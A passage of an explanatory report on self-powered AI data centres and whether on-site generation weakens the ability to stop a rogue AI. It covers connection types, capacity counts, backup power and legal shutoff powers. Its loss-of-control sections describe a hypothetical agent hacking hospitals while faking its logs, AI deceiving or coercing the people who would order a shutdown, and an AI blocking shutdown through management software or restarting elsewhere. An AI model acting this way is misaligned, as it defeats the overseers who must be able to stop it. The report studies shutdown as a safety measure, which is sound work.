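# Self-Powered AI Data Centres: Dependence on Human Society and the Safety Question

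## What it means for a data centre to power itself, and why some see a danger

An AI data centre is a building or campus full of computers that train AI models and run them for users. The computers and their cooling equipment draw electricity day and night. Engineers measure this power in megawatts (MW) and gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts), and they often quote a site's IT capacity, which is the power available to the computers, excluding cooling and losses. According to the Regulatory Assistance Project, a non-profit group that advises energy regulators, some newer sites use as much energy as a city. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is planning a campus in Effingham County, Georgia, that should need about 3,200 MW, according to NetNewsLedger's *OpenAI offers to reduce data-centre demand when power grids are strained* (2026).

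AI also packs this demand into less space. EPRI's *Reconciling the Value of Grid Interconnection and Speed to Power*, a paper from the American electricity industry's research institute, puts the power density of AI processors at up to ten times that of older, storage-focused facilities. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the engineering problems, reports that demand from AI processors also rises and falls faster.

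Companies usually buy their electricity from a utility. Power stations elsewhere feed a public network, a grid operator keeps supply and demand in balance, and the utility delivers the power. Nearly all data centres still depend on the grid, as EPRI notes, and keep their own batteries and generators, usually diesel, only as backup for when the normal supply fails.

A self-powered data centre gets its normal electricity from generators on or beside its site, whether or not it also has a grid connection. The usual fuel is natural gas. Developers had 59 such projects under way by July 2026, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026). Their main motive is speed, because a grid connection can take years. In August 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott paused new grid connections for data centres in his state (Taipei Times, 2026). Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou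 Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, estimate that a power plant for 1 GW of IT capacity costs about $5 billion and that an AI developer can earn this back in about 20 days of revenue. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells energy data to the industry, so the revenue figure deserves some caution. The business case does not involve escaping a shutdown order, so if self-supply has that effect, it is a by-product.

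### Four ways to connect a site

People in the industry use "behind-the-meter", "off-grid" and "islanded" almost interchangeably, but the safety question depends on the differences between them. The meter counts electricity at the point where a customer's wires meet the public network. Behind-the-meter generators are on the customer's side of that point and supply the site directly. The term doesn't specify whether the site can also draw on the grid, so Holbrook and colleagues sort sites by their grid connection. The last column of the table below shows what each type implies for anyone who tries to stop a site by cutting its grid supply.

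| Connection type | Normal supply | Effect of a grid cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Grid-supplied | The public grid, with on-site generation as backup only | Leaves the site on its backup |
| Grid-parallel | On-site generation, grid imports or both | Leaves the site with whatever its own plant can produce |
| Export-only | On-site generation; the site may send power to the grid but not take it | Removes the outlet for surplus power, but not the source of supply |
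| Off-grid | On-site generation, with no operating grid connection | None, since there is no connection to cut |

Grid-parallel sites differ a good deal in how much they depend on the grid. Holbrook and colleagues work through the example of a data centre that needs 1,000 MW at full load. If it can generate 250 MW itself and may import 1,000 MW, it takes three quarters of its power from the grid, and a cut-off leaves it with a quarter of what it needs, plus any backup. If it can generate 1,200 MW, it can carry the whole load itself, and a cut-off need not stop any of its computers, whether it may import 1,000 MW or only 250 MW. The import limit matters when the site's own plant fails. The site can then run entirely from the grid if it may import 1,000 MW, but if it may import only 250 MW, it must find 750 MW elsewhere or shed that much load. Knowing that a site has a grid connection therefore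 reveals little about whether outsiders could stop it, unless they also know how much of the load its own plant can carry.

A data centre supplied through a grid-connected plant is electrically part of the grid, even if the site only exports power and is easily mistaken for an off-grid one. The plant's generators turn in step with all the others on the grid and share their inertia, the steadying effect of many heavy machines spinning together. If the plant is suddenly separated from the grid, it has to withstand the disturbance without the other generators' support.

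Islanding is an operating state in which a grid-connected data centre opens the breaker at its connection and runs on its own generation. Bridge power is on-site generation meant to serve until a grid connection arrives, after which the generators can become backup. Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI, made this transition. Other developers want the grid as the backup. Holbrook and colleagues have seen plans for 99 or 99.9 per cent uptime in island mode, which allows roughly 88 or 9 hours of outage a year, with a grid connection expected to cut those hours by a factor of ten. A site can thus change type during its life. Joining the grid does not necessarily make it easier to switch off, because a site that keeps its old generators as backup keeps some ability to island.

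### The argument that something is lost

Some people worry about such sites because someone may one day need to stop an AI system quickly. A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. For instance, a system trained to score well on programming tests may learn to tamper with the scoring instead of writing better programs. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that is acting against their interests. Misalignment does not always lead to loss of control, because an operator may notice the misaligned system and switch it off. The popular term "rogue AI" blurs this distinction. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) applies it both to systems outside human control and to systems with unintended goals.

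*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition of loss of control, taken from the research organisation RAND, and distinguishes it from the more familiar problems of human misuse and malfunction. In those cases, the authorities can order the system's owner to act, but under loss of control that may not help. The paper gives the hypothetical example of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) that a mid-sized firm runs on rented computers. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, while feeding the firm false logs so that its monitoring shows nothing wrong.

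The scenario is invented, but some parts of it have precedents. In tests, AI agents have acquired and used accounts that their operators did not know about. It is unclear how likely the whole scenario is. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* reports no clear consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control, or on the best warning signs.

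The argument against self-powered sites has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI system runs on computers, and computers stop when their electricity stops.
2. Where the electricity comes from the public grid, people outside the company can withhold it.
3. A site with its own power plant keeps running when they do.
4. Therefore the spread of self-powered sites takes away one means of stopping a dangerous system.

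*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that authorities may need to shut down a data centre rapidly if a rogue autonomous AI is running there. Colgan and colleagues, a group led from Brown University, list on-site backup power among five failure modes that could defeat an order to cut off a rogue system's electricity. Their concern is backup at sites that normally use the grid. That backup lasts until the diesel tank is empty, whereas a site that always runs on its own plant could keep going for as long as fuel arrives. A writer in The Spectator has since raised the same worry about orbit, where several companies hope to put data centres and where nobody could walk in and unplug them.

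Withholding grid power from a data centre is technically feasible, but the legal basis for doing so is much weaker. Georgia Power, which will serve OpenAI's planned campus, would be able to reduce deliveries there when demand is high, and OpenAI has offered up to 1,000 MW of such flexibility. That is under a third of the campus's expected load, and it is meant to relieve a strained grid. An official who wanted to cut power to the whole campus because of what its computers were doing would need some other authority, and Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could now act swiftly within the law. On this view, a self-powered site avoids a shutoff that outsiders could physically carry out but have little legal means of ordering in time.

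There is better evidence that data centres keep running without the grid. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* reports that after a fault on a high-voltage line on 10 July 2024, several facilities switched to their own backup systems and about 1.5 GW of demand dropped off the grid. If backup equipment can power a site during a fault, a plant built to run continuously should be able to power it for longer, provided the plant keeps running when the site disconnects from the grid.

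Cutting power to a site stops its computers, but is less certain to stop the AI system, which can run in more than one place. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* describes shutdown as relatively straightforward, technically, while a system remains confined to data centres, and as perhaps infeasible once it has spread across personal computers. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, points out in the Arizona Daily Star's *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* that an agent consists of a model and a harness, the small program that directs it. If one company's model is shut off, the harness can call on another's. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. They also note that running a model takes far less computing than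 training one, so the sites that could host a rogue system are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than the giant campuses that attract attention.

In the remaining middle range of cases, a moderately dangerous system is running on hardware that people can identify. Colgan and colleagues call a grid cut-off "at best a weak backstop" even in these cases. They place it last of six responses because it is the least precise and the costliest. The first five, in order, are monitoring, withdrawal of the system's credentials, shutdown of the model by its developer, shutdown of the facility by its operator, and forced disconnection from the internet. None of these depends on who generates the electricity. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, thinks that stopping a single building or data centre could be "trivially easy", and his examples include literally pulling a plug, which a company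 with its own power plant can still do.

The company running a data centre may be unwilling to shut it down. *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns of human extinction from AI, argues that companies are reluctant to turn off systems that earn them revenue and have explained away earlier warning signs. Colgan and colleagues add that a capable system might deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown. Cutting the power from outside is most valuable in these cases, when the people inside will not or cannot act. The loss from self-supply is therefore real but narrow, because it weakens a fallback that was already slow and legally doubtful, in situations where the better options have failed.

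### Four kinds of independence

Even a site that no utility can switch off may depend on people in other ways. Independence from the grid means that its computers keep running when the public network stops supplying power. Independence from public authority would mean that no regulator, court or government could make the site stop. Independence from staff would mean that nobody had to be on the premises to keep the generators, cooling and computers working. Independence from human industry would mean that the site could do without the fuel, spare parts and new chips that an economy run by people provides.

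When a company builds its own power plant, its data centre becomes independent of the grid, and perhaps partly independent of public authority. The main counterargument to the safety worry is that the computers still depend on the staff who run the site and on the industry that supplies it.

The evidence is mixed on whether data centres that power themselves are less subject to public authority. Private generation brings additional rules, chiefly air-pollution permits, but developers have some choice over which jurisdiction's rules apply. xAI's second large data centre, Colossus 2, is in Tennessee, a few hundred metres from the Mississippi border, and its power plant is on the Mississippi side. The air permit was therefore not handled by the county that had dealt with Colossus 1, and Mississippi let the turbines run for up to a year without one, a decision that opponents are challenging in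 federal court. Texas has kept more public control. By May 2026, according to Holbrook and colleagues, the state's regulator had approved two arrangements that pair a data centre with an existing power plant. Both require the data centre to reduce its consumption or switch to backup, and the plant to return its full output to the grid, within 30 minutes of an instruction from the grid operator. A data centre with backup power may still be able to keep computing. Putting data centres in orbit could weaken public control further. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* warns that AI developers might exploit unclear jurisdiction over computers there.

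Generating power on site probably increases a data centre's need for staff and industry. OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, is to run on more than five hundred gas engines, which people will have to service. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is spending $3.4 billion on gas turbines to generate power on site, and TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* notes that this has made the company heavily reliant on natural gas supplies.

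Some critics of AI doom scenarios base their argument on this remaining dependence. A writer at AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed everyone would also destroy itself, because it needs electricity from a grid whose power plants are run by humans. The same is true of an on-site plant if humans run it. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI would preserve the dependence with a legal ban on robots that can do repair work only people can do now. Ajeya Cotra, who writes the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, agrees that AI systems would have to be able to keep running and multiplying with no humans alive before they could kill everyone without destroying themselves. But she thinks it plausible that AI systems could take and keep control of the world while people still did essential physical work for them.

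## How much AI computing runs on its own power

Developers have announced far more self-powered capacity than they have built. The most detailed public count comes from Cleanview, a research firm that tracks US energy and data-centre projects. *Bypassing the Grid*, by its chief executive, Michael Thomas, identified 59 American data centres with behind-the-meter plans in June 2026, totalling about 90 GW. About 2 GW of this was operating, at four projects, including 1,498 MW at xAI's Colossus 1 and 2. Another 1 GW or so was under construction, a little over a third of the total had permits, and the remaining 60 per cent existed only as announcements or early plans. Thomas used permits, company filings and satellite images, which makes his operating figure more reliable than one taken from press releases.

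He expected 2.8 to 3.2 GW to be running by the end of 2026, and between 5 and 13 GW by the end of 2027. The 2027 total would be 13 GW if every project with a signed tenant stayed on schedule, and 5 GW if many ran into permit delays.

The forecast for 2026 now looks too low. By late November, Cleanview had counted 4.9 GW operating and 15.8 GW under construction, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Part of the rise may come from a change in method, because in October Cleanview replaced its periodic report with a live tracker that follows each generating unit separately. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, which introduced the tracker, reported that operating capacity had nearly doubled since June and capacity under construction had roughly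 quadrupled. Doubling 2 GW gives a figure reasonably close to November's operating capacity, but quadrupling 1 GW gives only 4 GW, far below 15.8 GW, so the construction figure needs more caution.

These figures are for generators, which can produce more power than a site's computers use. Holbrook and colleagues at SemiAnalysis count IT capacity instead. They expected about 3 GW in the United States to run on behind-the-meter power by the end of 2026, although the same article also describes 3 GW as already running. The two firms' estimates are probably close, because the generators must also power the cooling and include spares. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, has a permit for 2,582 MW of gas engines to supply 1,400 MW of IT capacity, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. At that ratio, 4.9 GW of generators would support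 about 2.7 GW of IT capacity.

It is harder to say what share of all AI computing this represents. Grist's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* notes that the American government has no system for tracking data centres' electricity use. It describes a Harvard-led study that estimated that 403 of the largest American sites use 82 terawatt-hours a year, an average of about 9 GW, but that is probably an undercount. Kaufman, Wade and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Energy Is Poised to Set New Records in the US*, report a forecast from BloombergNEF, Bloomberg's energy research arm, that average demand from American data centres could reach 120 GW by 2035, roughly five times the current level. That implies about 24 GW today, of which 3 GW is an eighth.

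The share must be higher for AI alone, because many data centres do other work. If AI accounts for half of today's demand, and the self-powered sites mostly run AI, then about a quarter of American AI computing may already have its own power plant. This estimate is rough because it compares the capacity of self-powered sites with the average consumption of all data centres. In June, one company owned three quarters of the operating self-powered capacity.

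### Why the announced totals differ

Published totals for planned capacity range from about 11 GW to 186 GW, mainly because they measure different things. The lowest comes from Occam Edge, a firm that analyses infrastructure risk. Axios reports that Occam Edge found 12 projects, counting only those where on-site power is the main supply. Cleanview lists 59 because it includes any data centre that plans to build its own behind-the-meter power, even if it will connect to the grid later.

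OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, has a 350 MW gas plant. Oracle, OpenAI's partner there, has described the plant as backup because the site draws mainly on the grid, according to WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026). A count of self-powered data centres should therefore leave Abilene out, though a count of on-site plants could reasonably include it.

In March 2026, BloombergNEF counted 2 GW of gas plants operating at data centres worldwide and about 114 GW planned across 115 projects, almost 90 per cent of them in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). Eight months later the announced total had reached 181 GW, EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026) reports. *How AI is powered* (2026), from Better Data Center Project,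 a group that studies pollution from data centres, gives a similar total of 177 GW of planned gas capacity. The highest total, from the market-data company S&P Global, adds up the size of the data centres rather than of their power plants.

SemiAnalysis counts only firm orders that equipment makers have received. This is stricter than counting announcements, but some of the ordered machines will never power a data centre. Holbrook and colleagues themselves report that speculators have bought turbines without a site for them, and that a resale market is forming as projects fail.

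| Source of the count | Date (2026) | What it measures | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occam Edge, in Axios | July | Projects with on-site power as the main supply | 10.6 GW |
| SemiAnalysis (Holbrook and colleagues) | September | Firm equipment orders for behind-the-meter AI computing | 75 GW |
| Cleanview (Thomas) | June | US data centres that plan their own behind-the-meter power | About 90 GW |
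| Cleanview, in Newsroom America | October | Planned behind-the-meter gas plants at US data centres | Over 115 GW |
| BloombergNEF, in EconoTimes | November | Announced gas plants alongside data centres worldwide | 181 GW, of which 165 GW in the US |
| S&P Global | First quarter | Total size of North American data centres that plan on-site generation | About 186 GW |

A permit is weak evidence that a plant will be built. Holbrook and colleagues found that the developer of a proposed 560 MW fuel-cell plant in Texas paid a $900 fee and got a permit in under four weeks. Such a permit confirms that the equipment meets an emissions limit, but a developer can get one without a tenant, financing or a gas supply. The developers of another campus, Nexus Hubbard, have applied to run 5,230 MW of generators but have contracted for only enough gas to run about 750 MW. They may sign more gas contracts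 later, or they may have applied for more capacity than they will ever use.

Most of these firms also have a commercial interest in a fast-growing market. Cleanview charges $4,900 for the full version of its June report, and BloombergNEF, S&P Global and SemiAnalysis sell energy research or data. Occam Edge analyses risk, so it may gain customers when investors worry. Non-profit trackers have no such product to sell, but they are no more certain about which projects will be built. Global Energy Monitor (2026), which tracks power plants around the world, said in a statement that it is "nearly impossible" to tell speculative proposals from those with a real chance.

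### Why developers do not wait for the grid

In Northern Virginia, the wait for a grid connection grew from two years to as much as seven between 2022 and 2024, and Ohio's biggest utility stopped taking requests, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. By contrast, Texas approved a permit for a 360 MW gas plant at the Abilene campus six days after Crusoe, the campus's developer, applied. According to a column in the Taipei Times, on-site power typically takes about 18 months, while a grid connection takes four years or more.

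An AI data centre that starts earlier can earn billions of dollars more. Thomas estimates that a data centre can bring in $10 billion to $12 billion a year for each gigawatt. Holbrook and colleagues put the figure at $100 billion, probably because they count what an AI developer can charge for the use of its models rather than what the data centre itself earns. Even on the lower estimate, starting two and a half years earlier would bring in an extra $25 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt, at least five times the $5 billion cost of building a power plant. Not all of that revenue is profit, and the plant also needs fuel and maintenance, but the margin is wide enough for developers to accept inefficient generators if they arrive sooner.

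Generators also have queues, so on-site power is fastest for companies that can pay to skip them or make do with unusual equipment. Average delivery times for turbines in the United States have reached six years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal*. Anthropic avoided the wait by taking over orders, totalling 1.7 GW, that another company had placed about two years earlier and could not finance. Other developers buy smaller piston engines, or turbines designed for aircraft and ships, which manufacturers can deliver sooner.

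### How often own power is temporary

Companies that build their own power plants to start sooner may still join the grid once a connection is available. xAI got Colossus 1 working within months by running it on mobile gas turbines, which it trucked to Memphis in 2024, and later connected the site to the grid.

Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*, reports that the region's public utility also connected Colossus 2 to its network at the end of November 2026. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, now owns xAI's data centres. Musk claims that the connection will provide "almost a gigawatt", but the utility has not confirmed this figure.

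Unlike Colossus 1, Colossus 2 is keeping its own power as its main supply. SpaceX plans to remove the site's temporary turbines and has a permit for a permanent 1.2 GW gas plant. According to *马斯克宣布 SpaceX Colossus 2 数据中心接入美国最大公共电网*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, SpaceX has disclosed that a dedicated gas plant will be the main source, with more grid power added over time. Colossus 2 is becoming a grid-parallel site. If it grows to 1.7 GW, as SpaceX intends, the plant could supply at most about 70 per cent of its load. A grid cut-off would then force the site to shut down some computers once its batteries ran low, so the new connection gives outsiders some leverage over the site, but not enough to stop it.

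Many other developers want a grid connection eventually. Vantage runs a data centre in Virginia entirely on its own turbines and plans to join the grid later, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. Joule is building an off-grid campus in Utah, but its chief executive, Brock Andrus, told a conference held by the trade publication Latitude Media that his customers still want the grid as a "safety net", even if it arrives five or more years later. Gia Clark of the energy company Engie expects most isolated projects to connect in the end, because changes in fuel prices, technology or climate policy could otherwise make them uneconomic.

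BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) warns, however, that developers may find it profitable to keep running plants they meant to be temporary. The warning is about carbon emissions, but such plants would also keep a site able to run without the grid. Some large campuses, including OpenAI's in Shackelford County, are designed to be off-grid from the start. Even with the published totals, it is unclear how many sites will have no grid connection in ten years.

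### The dispute over how much will be built

Jigar Shah, an energy investor, calls off-grid power "a flimsy way to deploy AI" and predicts that much of the announced capacity will never appear. Christian Okoye, the founder of Occam Edge, told Axios that power engineers doubt whether off-grid sites can meet their reliability targets. He compares the sites to the optical fibre that telecoms companies laid during the dotcom boom and then left unused.

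One argument against these projects is the cost of reliability. When a power station fails, a grid can draw on others, but an isolated site must buy spare generators that sit idle most of the time. Amanda Peterson Corio, who runs data-centre energy at Google, made this objection in March 2026, but Google is now installing 930 MW of off-grid turbines at a campus in Texas, according to Holbrook and colleagues.

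Some projects exist mainly on paper. Developers often pursue several sites while intending to build only one, according to *Bypassing the Grid*, the February edition of Cleanview's count. Fermi America has announced an 11 GW campus in Amarillo, Texas, and describes it as under construction. But when Cleanview checked satellite images in mid-2026, it saw that there had been no noticeable building work for months. Without a tenant, Fermi could not raise the money to build.

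SemiAnalysis replies that critics have misread the economics, because starting early is worth so much that developers will pay for spare machines, accept lower efficiency and work through the engineering problems. Holbrook and colleagues cite the 75 GW of firm orders, about 20 GW of which came in the second quarter of 2026, and note that the number of manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data centres rose from 12 to 22 in one year. They also argue that suppliers of on-site power face stiffer contractual penalties for delay than most utilities do. But they concede that permits, pipelines and labour shortages are delaying projects, and that talk of unreliable equipment is increasingly common. Latitude Media's October 2026 newsletter *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout* also reports that some developers are breaking their turbines and calling in outside help.

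SemiAnalysis argues that companies will install a lot of behind-the-meter equipment, while Andrus and the other speakers at the Latitude Media conference argued that fully off-grid sites will supply only a small share of AI's power. Both could be right if most self-powered sites end up with a grid connection.

Developers have since built some of these plants, and operating capacity in November 2026 was already close to the low end of Thomas's range for the end of 2027. Operating and under-construction capacity together came to about 21 GW, less than a fifth of what developers had announced, which suggests that most announced plants are still far from being built.

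Even serious projects have been slower than their backers suggested. In September, Holbrook and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's Shackelford County campus would start "imminently". In late November, Cleanview still described its construction as well under way, and the campus had only just received the permit for its full set of engines. The earlier permit covered less than half of what the campus needs. Other sites, however, start with almost no press coverage. When Cleanview launched its tracker in October, it mentioned one such plant, which had recently begun operating and was already one of the largest of its kind in the country.

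S&P Global's forecast falls between those of the two camps. The company expects on-site plants to serve 22 to 32 GW of data-centre demand by the end of the decade, at most about a sixth of the capacity of the projects it lists. That would be several times what is running today, and about a quarter of the data-centre capacity that North America adds by 2030.

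## What happens in a data centre when grid power is cut

When grid power is cut, an ordinary data centre keeps running because its equipment switches automatically to backup batteries and generators. How long it can run on them depends mainly on how much fuel the site holds.

### How the backup takes over

When grid power is cut, the voltage on the incoming line falls. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) between that line and the computers monitors the voltage and switches the computers to a battery if it drops too far. Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, writes in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026) that the switch takes a fraction of one cycle of the alternating current, or less than a sixtieth of a second. The generators then receive a signal to start.

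The batteries supply power during brief disturbances or, in a full outage, until a generator has started, according to the *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids. The generator then feeds the UPS, which continues to supply the computers. Some sites have a few large UPS units of 2 to 5 MW each, while others put a small one of 3 or 4 kW in every rack of computers. A third design has no battery and uses the momentum of a heavy flywheel to keep the power flowing until a diesel engine takes over.

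Cooling is more vulnerable, because the UPS often supplies only the computers. The cooling equipment then has no power until the generators start. If they fail to start, the cooling stays off and the computers soon lose power too. Operators could add a UPS big enough for the whole building, according to *Near miss highlights need for new grid codes* (Smolaks, 2026), an analysis from the data-centre certifier Uptime Institute.

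If the grid voltage recovers, a battery-based UPS normally returns the computers to the grid automatically, but staff usually have to switch a flywheel system back by hand. Many data centres also count voltage dips, and after three within a minute they stay on backup power until someone reconnects them. *Mitigating Data Center Impact on Grid Stability* (Talukdar, Marti and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual trigger at about 70 to 80 per cent of normal voltage. In a deliberate cut-off the voltage would not recover, so the site would stay on its generators whatever its design.

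### How long the fuel lasts

Once the generators carry the load, the remaining time follows from a simple division:

hours of running = stored fuel ÷ fuel burned per hour

A hypothetical site that stores 200,000 litres of diesel and burns 10,000 litres an hour at full load can run its generators for 20 hours, or for 40 if the operator switches off enough computers to halve the burn rate. Deliveries averaging 5,000 litres an hour would also let it run for 40 hours at full load, because the tanks would lose only 5,000 litres an hour. Deliveries of 10,000 litres an hour would keep the site running for as long as the generators kept working.

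Anyone trying to stop a site by cutting its grid supply would therefore have to stop the fuel tankers too. The full-load figure may also be misleading if only one AI system matters, because an operator could shut down most of the building and save the fuel for the machines running that system, provided the fuel can reach the right generators.

### The Virginia events

The best evidence that data centres can leave the grid suddenly comes from Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of them. At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a conductor on a 230 kV transmission line pulled loose and caused a short circuit. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents preliminary findings from the grid operator, PJM, and the local utility, Dominion. Dominion's engineers suspect that badly tightened bolts had made a joint overheat. Protective equipment disconnected the line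 within three cycles, tried several times to reconnect it and then left it off.

According to PJM, data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup generation. The loss of demand raised the network voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW of data-centre load to leave the grid. PJM's total load fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, a net drop of 3,779 MW. This is 290 MW less than the two losses combined. Neither PJM nor Dominion explains the difference, but some of the first data centres may have returned before the others left. In Dominion's own area, demand fell by more than a fifth.

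Dominion said that the data centres' own control systems had disconnected them from the grid, McLaughlin reported for Reuters that day. Nobody had ordered them to disconnect. Similar events on 10 July 2024 and 17 February 2025 had each taken about 1,500 MW of load off the grid. The 2024 event involved 60 data centres, according to the trade publication DCD. NERC found that about 1,260 MW of that event's load left at the third voltage dip and did not return for hours, mostly because of the counting scheme. In 2026, the data centres were back on the grid within 30 minutes.

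In all three cases, the data centres disconnected from a grid that was still working. The events show that these sites can run without the grid for half an hour, and in some cases for hours, but not how they would cope with a cut-off lasting days. The events still weaken the argument that self-powered sites take away a means of stopping an AI system, because an ordinary site that buys all its electricity can already outlast a short cut-off, and having its own power plant would only let it run for longer.

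American authorities can already call on data centres' backup generators to relieve the grid without stopping the computers. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Period of Hot Weather* (2026) describes a federal order from July 2026 that allowed PJM to direct backup generators to run as a last resort. Inside Climate News' *Data Centers in PJM Grid Can Rely Solely on Generators* reports that the department has identified more than 35 GW of backup power at data centres and industrial sites.

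The risk to the grid is a fairly weak reason not to disconnect a single campus deliberately, especially if the operator can reduce generation beforehand. After the 2024 event, John Moura of NERC warned that the grid "is not designed to withstand the loss of 1,500MW data centers", as DCD reports. But two years later, PJM lost about two and a half times as much load and was back within its operating limits in nine minutes. The second wave does suggest, however, that abruptly disconnecting one very large site could push its neighbours onto backup power too.

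Regulators now want data centres to stay connected during brief disturbances. Texas adopted such a rule in July 2026 for new facilities above 75 MW, according to Smolaks, and PJM expects national requirements in 2027. NERC has also asked grid planners to collect each site's UPS settings and the timing of its return to the grid, which would help outsiders predict how it will react to losing supply. These measures should prevent many unnecessary switches to backup power, but they leave the batteries and generators in place, so they do little to make a site easier to shut down.

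### Whether the computers kept running

PJM and Dominion measured how much electricity the data centres drew from the grid, but not how much computing continued. Savalia writes in Power Magazine that a facility that switches to backup normally "keeps computing without dropping a transaction". He designs such systems and is describing how they should work, so this is weaker evidence than a record of what the computers did on 22 July. NERC spoke to data-centre owners after the 2024 event and established that their loads had moved to backup power, but it did not report how many computers failed.

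Some indirect evidence suggests that most of them stayed on. According to Dominion's slides in Wharton, the two affected clusters process 70 per cent of the world's internet traffic. Even if that figure is much too high, users would probably have noticed if a large share of the machines had stopped. McLaughlin mentions flickering lights and noisy refrigerators in people's homes, but no failure of online services. This is not conclusive, because cloud companies can move work to other sites when some of their machines fail. A better test would compare each data centre's service records with the time of the fault. But the companies have not disclosed which sites switched to backup, or how many, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews' *Сбой в «Аллее дата-центров» привёл к мгновенному отключению 3 ГВт мощностей* (2026).

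Backup systems sometimes fail. ServerNews also reports that power and cooling problems at a data centre in the Netherlands took down part of Google's cloud for almost 15 hours. The number of such incidents each year may be rising. DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* describes a sharp increase, although there are also more data centres than before. Cutting grid power could therefore stop some computers at once, but nobody could rely on it to stop a particular AI system.

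### Stopping the machines from inside

People inside the building can cut the power more reliably, because they can cut it between the backup supply and the computers. If they open only the main breaker at the grid connection, the backup takes over, as it would in a utility cut-off. If they also prevent the generators from starting, the computers run until the batteries are empty. Opening the breakers between the UPS and the computers stops the machines immediately, unless each rack has its own battery.

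An emergency power-off control, typically a covered button near the exit of a computer room, disconnects the room's equipment from both the normal supply and the UPS. It is meant to protect people from fire and electric shock. Some data centres do without one, partly because an accidental press would shut down the whole room. A large campus would need many of these controls.

| Control | Effect on the computers | Who can normally use it |
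|---|---|---|
| Utility's breaker on the incoming line | Leaves them on batteries, then generators | The utility or grid operator |
| Site's main breaker | The same | The site's electrical staff |
| Generator controls | Stop them when the batteries run down, if the grid supply is also off | The site's electrical staff |
| Breakers after the UPS | Stop a hall, a row or a few racks at once, unless the racks have batteries | The site's electrical staff |
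| Emergency power-off | Stops a whole room, where the control covers every battery | Anyone in or near the room |
| Software shutdown | Stops chosen programs or machines | Administrators, often from a distance |

Everything in the table except the controls on the grid connection also works at a self-powered site. Shutting down the generators is even more effective at an off-grid site because the computers have no grid supply to fall back on.

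The people who can reach the breakers and the people who can shut down the software often work for different companies. A landlord's technicians can cut the power to a hall without knowing what is running there. The AI developer that rents the hall can stop its own programs but may have no access to the electrical equipment. In an emergency, each might need the other's help.

None of the electrical controls can target a single AI workload. A breaker cuts power to everything on its circuit. This is acceptable if one training run fills the hall, but a model in everyday use may run as many copies, on machines spread among those that serve other customers. Staff might have to shut down the whole building to stop every copy by cutting power.

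Administrators can use software to shut down only the machines an AI system is using, provided they know which machines those are and the management software still carries out their commands. An AI system that had gained control of that software could block the shutdown or restart itself on another machine. It could not use the software to block a hand-operated breaker, but it might be able to interfere with one controlled over a network. Even a complete power cut leaves the model in storage, ready to run again when the power returns, and doesn't affect copies at other sites.

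## Who outside the company can stop a self-powered site

The companies that run a data centre control the equipment inside it. To stop the computers, an outsider must have the legal power either to cut off something the site needs or to order the people inside to act. In the United States, the most direct powers of this kind depend on a grid connection, so a company with its own generators can avoid many of them.

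### Shutoff powers that depend on the grid

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) requires utilities to be able to cut off large new customers when power runs short. Before connecting such a customer to the high-voltage transmission network, a utility must have a procedure for curtailing the customer's load and any equipment the procedure requires. The rule covers loads connected after 31 December 2025, except for certain critical industrial customers and natural gas facilities.

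*Texas legislature adopts new law regarding large load interconnection and operation*, a summary by the law firm Butler Snow, describes the mandatory shutoff equipment rule as covering all non-critical loads at transmission voltage. This fits the wording better than the description in Utility Dive, an energy trade publication, which applies the rule to loads of 75 MW or more. That threshold appears in other parts of the law. A large AI campus on the grid is covered under either reading.

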